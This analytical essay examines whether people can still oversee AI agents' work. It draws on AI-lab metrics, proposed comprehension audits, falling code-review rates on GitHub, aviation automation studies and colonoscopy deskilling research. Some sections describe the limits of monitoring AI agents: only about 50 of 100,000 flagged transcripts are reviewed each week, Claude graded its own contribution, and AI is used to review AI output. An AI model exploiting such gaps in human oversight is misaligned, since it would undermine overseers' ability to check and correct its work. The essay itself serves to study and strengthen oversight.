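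Reading time is a better measure of how much there is to check than agent hours, because an agent can write pages of code in a minute or repeat a failing test all afternoon. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that the estimate starts from the average amount of text per session and covers only reading it. The estimate is therefore too low for a thorough review, which takes longer than reading, but too high if much of the text is intermediate steps that nobody needs to see. The trend in reading time would be more useful than its level, because once reading time exceeds the whole week, nobody can review everything.

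Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring the results and building tools that show what agents are doing. The share of Claude sessions about managing agents rose from 10% to 22% in a year. Anthropic derived the 22% from summaries of chats, which can take anywhere from a minute to a day, so it doesn't measure time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, mistakenly describes it as a share of employees' time.

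More meta-work probably means that engineers oversee more, but the need for oversight seems to have grown faster. 腾讯科技 reported that the amount of code each engineer submitted rose fivefold in six months. Unless the new tools made each hour of supervision far more productive, engineers gave each line less attention.

‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’ (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. This bottleneck is partly good for control, because an agent that has to wait cannot go ahead without a person. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If managers regard waiting as waste, they can eliminate it by requiring fewer approvals.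 Waiting time would also fall if staff answered faster, so a company should publish it together with its permission lists so readers can tell which happened.

Anthropic's headcount tripled in a year, which by itself would suggest that its capacity for oversight is growing. But junior staff fell from 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Experienced people are probably better reviewers today, though a company that hires few beginners will eventually have to recruit experts who trained elsewhere.

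### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a second set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

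Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

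Claude assessed its own contribution and could have overstated or understated it. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, bias in Claude's grading is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The level is less certain than the rise because the boundary between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement.

Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise and approve work at AL4 without understanding it. The 26% figure is therefore better evidence of the demand for oversight than of how much oversight is achieved. Anthropic's earlier study of agents' autonomy has the same weakness.

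Anthropic reports that software examines agents' completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. According to IT之家, people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. This may be a sensible use of their time if the software ranks the transcripts well, but it makes them dependent on that ranking.

OpenAI has published comparable data on the speed of its experiments, its researchers' use of coding agents, how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, and how often people have to intervene. The last of these comes closest to measuring human understanding, but a researcher who steps in because a program crashed may not have read any of its code.

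Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts under the name roon said that they have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has written, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote all three. These are individual remarks, and staff who understand their work well have less reason to post about it.

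### Checking the companies' figures

Companies have reasons to distort such figures in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that sells agents may prefer to overstate it, and researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's employment study, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing.

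Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in a February 2026 report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating R&D. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the survey provided little evidence about that risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more when few people answer.

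METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended running a larger survey with finer answer options and using other sources of evidence that could give earlier warning.

Outside evaluators can correct such mistakes only if they can see the data and discuss it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Even unredacted, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

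### Examining the people instead of the work

None of these figures measures whether staff understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with "comprehension audits". They would question the people who directed a piece of work and accepted its results, regardless of how much of it AI did. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and might involve hundreds of agents running at once.

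Auditors choose the work and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions. They must also know the findings and the analysis well. The auditors do not ask them to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. No one person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important point.

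In a fictional example from the paper, a team has built software that scores newly trained models and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says the ranking excludes unfinished runs. A colleague reads the code and finds that it gives unfinished runs the median score on any test they did not complete, so one of them could be ranked best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

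If a team fails an audit, development of the work stops, along with any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. A team with gaps in less critical areas gets a conditional pass and a deadline. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release and force it to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, and managers may not punish individuals for what an audit reveals. The audits would set fixed consequences for poor understanding, whereas companies' published metrics have no agreed level that triggers action.

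No company has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could be because the staff understand their work well or because the audits are bad at finding gaps. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. The idea is simple enough for other institutions to use. A bank, for example, could pick some loans a credit officer had recently approved and ask her to justify them without the model's output.

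### Why 17 audits

If auditors choose work at random, a small number of audits can detect a widespread problem. Let f be the proportion of a company's work that would fail. One audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f, so n independent audits all find none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ p

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of audits that will do, rounded up to a whole number:

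n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

According to Bodkin and colleagues, if 25% of the work would fail an audit, auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure (n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up).

| Proportion that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula does not include company size, so 17 audits would be enough for a company with thousands of projects as well as for one with a hundred. But finding one failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. If all 17 audited projects passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%. And if only 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding a failure, so a single failure does not mean that a quarter of the work would fail.

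The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the share of audits that reveal a failure falls from 25% to 12.5%, and they need 35 audits. The formula further assumes that failures are independent. If most of them come from one overworked team, auditors who choose other teams could miss the problem, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest spreading random audits across the organisation.

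### What happened to code review in open-source projects

AI companies rarely let outsiders see their code reviews, but open-source projects conduct theirs in public. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,135 AI projects from 224 organisations on the site. Pull requests are proposed changes that other people can review before the project accepts them. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

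Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. By the end, 17% of pull requests had detectable traces of AI, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

The table leaves out a small group of accounts that submit changes in bulk. Its last two rows follow from totals in the paper.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
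| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 370 | 600 | 770 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The review rate for code without detected AI stayed near 80%, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for this code and to 36% for code with detected AI. The review rate alone would not have shown this decline.

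Comments per thousand lines fell mostly because changes became much longer. Reviewers also wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change. Overall, they wrote about twice as many comments a month as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. Both totals grew partly because more projects were active by 2026. But in the 332 projects active throughout, comments per thousand lines fell almost as much, to 52% of the earlier rate for code without detected AI and 36% for code with it.

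Review was rarest for the 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all accepted changes grew from 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI. The review rate fell much less in the continuously active projects, where people reviewed 44% of these accounts' accepted changes in June 2026.

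### Fewer comments, or better code?

Reviewers might comment less because there is less to criticise. AI may write cleaner code than people, and automatic tools can catch small mistakes before a person reviews the code. The line counts also include generated and copied files, which reviewers have always skipped. If AI tools add many of these files, comments per line will fall even if reviewers are just as attentive.

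Better AI code would not obviously explain why comments also fell by more than half on code without detected AI, though some of that code probably came from AI too. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline is "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems right. The defects metric that Chan and colleagues propose could help settle the question. If the code has improved, serious defects per thousand lines should fall both during review and after release, but if reviewers are missing more, a growing share of defects should turn up after release.

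### Can AI review AI?

A more fundamental objection is that people don't need to keep up if AI can review the work. An AI reviewer can read every line, doesn't get approval fatigue, and costs much less than an engineer. Programmers already rely on compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Chan and colleagues use the comparison with compilers to show how automation can let people build more complex things that still behave roughly as intended.

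Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful safeguard but not a substitute for human understanding. They put the burden of proof on those who would remove people, and note that even researchers who want to fully automate AI research consider its safety an open problem.

The compiler comparison is limited because compilers translate precise instructions by fixed rules and rarely have bugs, while an agent has to interpret a vague request. An AI reviewer may misread the request in the same way, and if the agent and reviewer share a model, their errors probably overlap. The comparison works better for computer-checked proofs, although someone still has to check that the agent proved the right statement.

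A company can test part of the objection by comparing the defects later found in similar code reviewed by AI, by people, or by both. If AI alone did as well as both, having people read every line would add little to quality. But the company's staff might still be unable to explain what their systems do, which they would need to know to decide what to change or when to stop.

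## What aviation shows about keeping manual skill

People who supervise a machine instead of doing its work may eventually be unable to do the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can, leaving operators mostly to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operators must then handle rare, difficult cases without the routine work that would have prepared them.

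An experienced operator changes a setting with a few small adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and can't easily tell whether a fault or her own mistakes are causing the swings. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so an out-of-practice operator faces a task that requires more skill than usual.

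Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand also knew what the plant had been doing for the past hour. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm cannot do this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work.

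Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Her final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to step in. Aviation has been a test of her argument for decades, because pilots spend most of each flight monitoring an autopilot.

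### Hand-flying and thinking

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make.

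The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While arriving at an unfamiliar airport with the autopilot on, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 1 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. Without the autopilot or flight director, they missed 7 speeds and 5 altitudes. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a modest decline.

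The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. They could operate the equipment but often lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one of the recorded errors.

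Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the system that would normally identify the fault. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But 15 of them followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, which happens when the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

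Inattention may explain part of the problem. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlation fits this idea, but conscientious pilots might concentrate better and, for other reasons, navigate better too.

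Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. But its results match an older experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. This is a concern for banks and ministries, because assessing a loan or drafting a regulation is almost entirely mental work.

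### Recent practice and long experience

Long experience does not seem to protect pilots' manual skills. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. They flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine out, then had to climb away because they couldn't see the runway. In the previous month, they had flown 25 flights on average but only three manual approaches.

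Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as having desirable manual skills and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. All of them had passed the licence check beforehand, so pass/fail records would not have shown this difference. Airlines need to keep the scores to detect declining skill early.

Total flying hours did not predict performance, but pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 with airspeed variability, after adjusting for total hours). Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation. Ebbatson compared practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant results, where three or four would be expected by chance.

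The pilots who hand-fly most may be those who were already good at it. Pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22" in which turning off the autopilot meant more work and a risk of straying outside the permitted limits, but leaving it on meant losing skill.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, however keen they are. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline flew a manual approach to Munich after the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown.

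| Group | Average landings in the past 30 days | Average total flying hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 14,969 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. The type of flying predicted this better than any other factor, including total flight hours and time since flight school.

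However, the two groups also flew different aircraft, with short-haul pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots in an A340 simulator. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that this could have affected the results, but argue that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. An experiment that randomly assigned pilots to more or less hand-flying would be more convincing.

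A pilot's control movements may reveal a loss of skill before the aircraft's path does. In Ebbatson's study, pilots with more manual flying experience over their careers stayed no closer to the correct path than those with less, but they made smaller or fewer control movements. A pilot whose skill is fading may compensate for a while by working harder. If the same is true of office work, staff could start taking longer to do a task unaided before the quality of their results falls.

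### What airlines and regulators measure

Aviation has four main indicators of manual skill, and each can mislead.

| Indicator | Who collects it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent hand-flying | Some airlines, from flight data | Whether the flying was difficult |
| Deviation from the correct path in a simulator | Examiners and researchers | How pilots handle surprises |
| Unusual events in recorded flight data | Airlines' safety departments | Why they happened, and what pilots avoid doing |
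| Recent flying experience | Airlines and pilots, under regulators' rules | Whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying |

Rules on recent experience are the oldest of these. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who have not flown on instruments in the past six months may not do so. But regulators wrote these rules for people who had stopped flying, so a busy airline pilot can easily meet them even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

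Time spent hand-flying would measure practice more directly, but few airlines seem to track it. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, oversees pilots' use of automation. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

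Simulator checks measure skill instead of practice, but pilots can prepare for them. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can" during a check, to avoid mistakes. A study of 30 US airline pilots, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010, tried to get around this by having them fly manoeuvres without a briefing. According to the Office of Inspector General, average scores for each manoeuvre ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, and pilots needed a 4 to meet FAA standards. Yet 80% of the pilots had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Either they practised less than they thought, or their practice was too easy.

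Airlines can also monitor skill on real flights, because aircraft record their speed, position and control movements. At one airline outside Europe, these recordings showed that 25–30% of pilots made large rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though the landings weren't necessarily bad enough to attract attention. Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, presented this finding at a 2025 training conference, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025).

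However, monitoring can discourage the practice that maintains the skill. Advani had also surveyed just over 20 airlines, and some respondents said pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear the monitoring software will flag their deviations. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less. The survey was small and relied on what training managers and chief pilots said about their own airlines, but the effect is plausible. A bank that recorded every disagreement with its loan model as a possible error could make its loan officers similarly reluctant to use their own judgement.

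About 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines said they did know, though Advani doubted some of their answers. One problem is that safety departments usually hold the flight data while training departments decide what pilots practise.

### Thirteen years of advice

The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) told airlines that manual handling errors were increasing and that continuous use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to include more hand-flying in training.

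Three years later, the inspector general's auditors found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more than before. Two of the nine airlines the auditors had picked at random discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its own managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew in them. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed stated how long pilots had to fly manually.

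The auditors were also concerned about monitoring, which becomes the pilots' main job when the autopilot is flying. In a study published in 1994, investigators had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. Yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring.

The Office of Inspector General asked the FAA to define metrics for pilots' monitoring skills and to set standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA refused to base training on metrics and offered to define monitoring duties instead. On manual practice, it cited its 2013 rule requiring more manual flying in simulators, including arrivals, departures, stalls and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

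The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) went further than the alert by giving detailed guidance on hand-flying, managing automation and monitoring. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The guidance remains in force but is not mandatory.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. Its non-binding bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly by hand, given the weather, traffic and the crew's experience, and to use flight data to weigh the benefits of hand-flying against any loss of precision. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.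 EASA's caution is reasonable, since each practice flight adds a small risk now to reduce a larger but rarer one later. Nobody has published good estimates of both risks.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The airspeed readings were unreliable for about a minute at most, and the aircraft would have kept flying safely if the crew had held its pitch and thrust roughly where they were.

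Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the co-pilot who was flying mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

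The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude, the report found. It also identified problems unrelated to manual skill. The crew were startled and stopped dividing the work properly, no display clearly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the flight director may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed became very low, so it could start again when the co-pilot lowered the nose.

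Haslbeck and colleagues list the crash among accidents that exposed poor manual flying due to a lack of recent practice and training. The BEA's findings support lack of training as a cause much more strongly than lack of recent practice. Apparently nobody had taught the co-pilots how to handle this situation, and the investigators did not show that they had once known how and then forgotten. An airline that tracked its pilots' scores over time would have seen no decline, because the pilots had never had the skill.

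More hand-flying on ordinary flights would not have filled this gap either. The rules for reduced vertical spacing between aircraft above 29,000 feet generally require the autopilot. Pilots can therefore only practise manual flight at cruising altitude in a simulator, and only if their training includes it. Bainbridge noted that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

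### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying has become far safer as automation has spread, even if automation erodes pilots' skills. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. EASA says automation has contributed substantially to flight safety by making routine procedures more precise and giving pilots more time to watch what is happening. Better engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also helped, so the figures don't measure how much of the improvement came from automation.

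Flying can become safer even as pilots lose skill, because automation reduces how often they need it. The following figures are invented to show how these effects combine. Suppose that pilots who fly everything by hand have two fatal accidents per million flights, and that once an autopilot takes over, they need to step in unexpectedly on only 100 flights per million.

| | Takeovers that end in a fatal accident | Fatal accidents per million flights |
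|---|---|---|
| Everything flown by hand | – | 2.0 |
| Autopilot, pilots in practice | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |
| Autopilot, pilots out of practice | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |

The accident rate halves even though the pilots become five times as likely to crash when they have to take over. But four-fifths of the remaining accidents would not happen if the pilots had stayed in practice. An airline in this position should keep the autopilot and train its pilots more. It also can't use its accident rate to measure their skill, since the rate fell while their skill got much worse.

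The same reasoning applies to a bank whose loan model makes fewer mistakes than its officers did. The bank may have fewer bad loans but no longer be able to lend without the model. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model fails and how many loans each failure affects. A failed autopilot usually endangers one aircraft, while a faulty loan model can misjudge every application the bank receives.

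### What other institutions lack

Aviation has several ways of detecting and limiting skill loss that most other institutions lack. Airline pilots must pass regular checks to keep flying, while a credit officer may never have to show that she can still assess a loan alone. Examiners can also score a pilot against the correct path and speed, whereas experts would disagree about the right answer for many loans and most policy decisions.

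Pilots can practise emergencies in simulators without endangering anyone. Airliner simulators are expensive, but a bank could make a basic lending simulator from old loan files with the model's recommendations removed. Bainbridge thought that even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of an industrial process. Casner and colleagues point to evidence that ordinary computer-based simulators may help maintain pilots' thinking skills. Banks and ministries could therefore afford such practice much more easily than airlines can, though staff would need time away from their normal work.

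Independent investigators also examine serious aviation accidents, and regulators require airlines to report many lesser incidents. Searchers spent nearly two years looking for Air France 447's flight recorders before recovering them from the ocean floor. Nobody makes a comparable effort to find out why a bank refused a loan to a sound business.

Perhaps the most important difference is that airlines must still put two qualified pilots on every large passenger aircraft. The studies above therefore measure how well people keep a skill when they stay in the job and can return to using it. A bank that automates lending can dismiss its credit officers. Refresher training would not then restore the skill, and the bank would have to hire and train new officers.

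## Skill loss among doctors and programmers who use AI

A bank that keeps all its credit officers may still find that they can't assess a loan without the model. An officer may have lost the skill, or she may have joined after the model arrived and never learned it. She may also still have the skill but no longer use it, like the participants in the heart-sound trial who classified a sound correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This last case does not count as deskilling. Each case needs a different remedy. Practice can restore a faded skill, a beginner needs teaching, and an officer who has stopped using her judgement may only need more time for each file.

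### Testing people without the tool

The basic indicator is how well people do the work without the tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ for their unaided ability afterwards. The tests should show whether the person still has the skill after a delay and can apply it to new problems. People also improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to AI, so an institution should subtract the change among similar people who did not use it:

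effect of AI on skill = (K₁ − K₀ for AI users) − (K₁ − K₀ for non-users)

An experiment with logic puzzles shows why it matters to compare AI users with people who work without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles in three phases, and some could ask an AI for help in the second. Between the first and last phases, scores rose by 1.32 for people who could get help cheaply and by 1.95 for people without AI. The estimated effect of AI is therefore −0.63, although testing only the AI users would have shown an improvement. The difference is weak evidence because it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

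Recruits who never learned the skill have no earlier score, so the bank would have to compare those who trained with the model to those who trained without it, after the same number of months. An unused skill is the hardest to identify because it looks the same as a lost one during ordinary work. The bank could switch the model off for a week or two and test its officers again. If their scores recover that quickly, they probably still had the skill.

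Records of how people use AI cannot replace these tests because, as Fan points out, they contain tasks and outputs but not what the users could have done alone. Users' output and their unaided ability can move in opposite directions. On one learning platform that Fan cites, students' results on unsupervised work rose after ChatGPT came out, while their results on supervised memory tests fell. Most employers see only the equivalent of the unsupervised work.

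### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

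*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that started using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because of a trial at the centres, the AI was on some days and off others, which made it possible to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

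| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and became less motivated and focused when it was off.

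A hospital that compared only days with AI and days without it would have concluded that AI raised detection by about 3 points, and would have missed that both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also become used to it.

But the 25.3% is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the fall. If something else had made all colonoscopies less thorough, detection would have fallen on both kinds of day. (After adjustment, the fall on days with AI was not statistically significant.)

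### What else changed in Poland

The four centres were also busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the rate could have fallen because doctors were tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In that case they still had the skill but weren't using it.

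Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which would also happen if those centres' rates had been high by chance in the first three months. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy did not change.

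Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of several letters to the journal about the study, warned against treating the study as a reason to retreat from AI. They argued that doctors who no longer need to watch every frame for growths may put that effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Budzyń and colleagues replied to the letters that their study was only meant to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials would have to determine whether the effect is real.

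### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

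| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors is within the margin of error, and would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors took about two years to reach the last phase and would normally have improved in that time, so what they learned from practice could hide any harm from AI.

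Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may last only as long as doctors keep using AI. That would be more consistent with doctors not using a skill than with losing it. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) does not fit this explanation well. One Japanese centre had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline.

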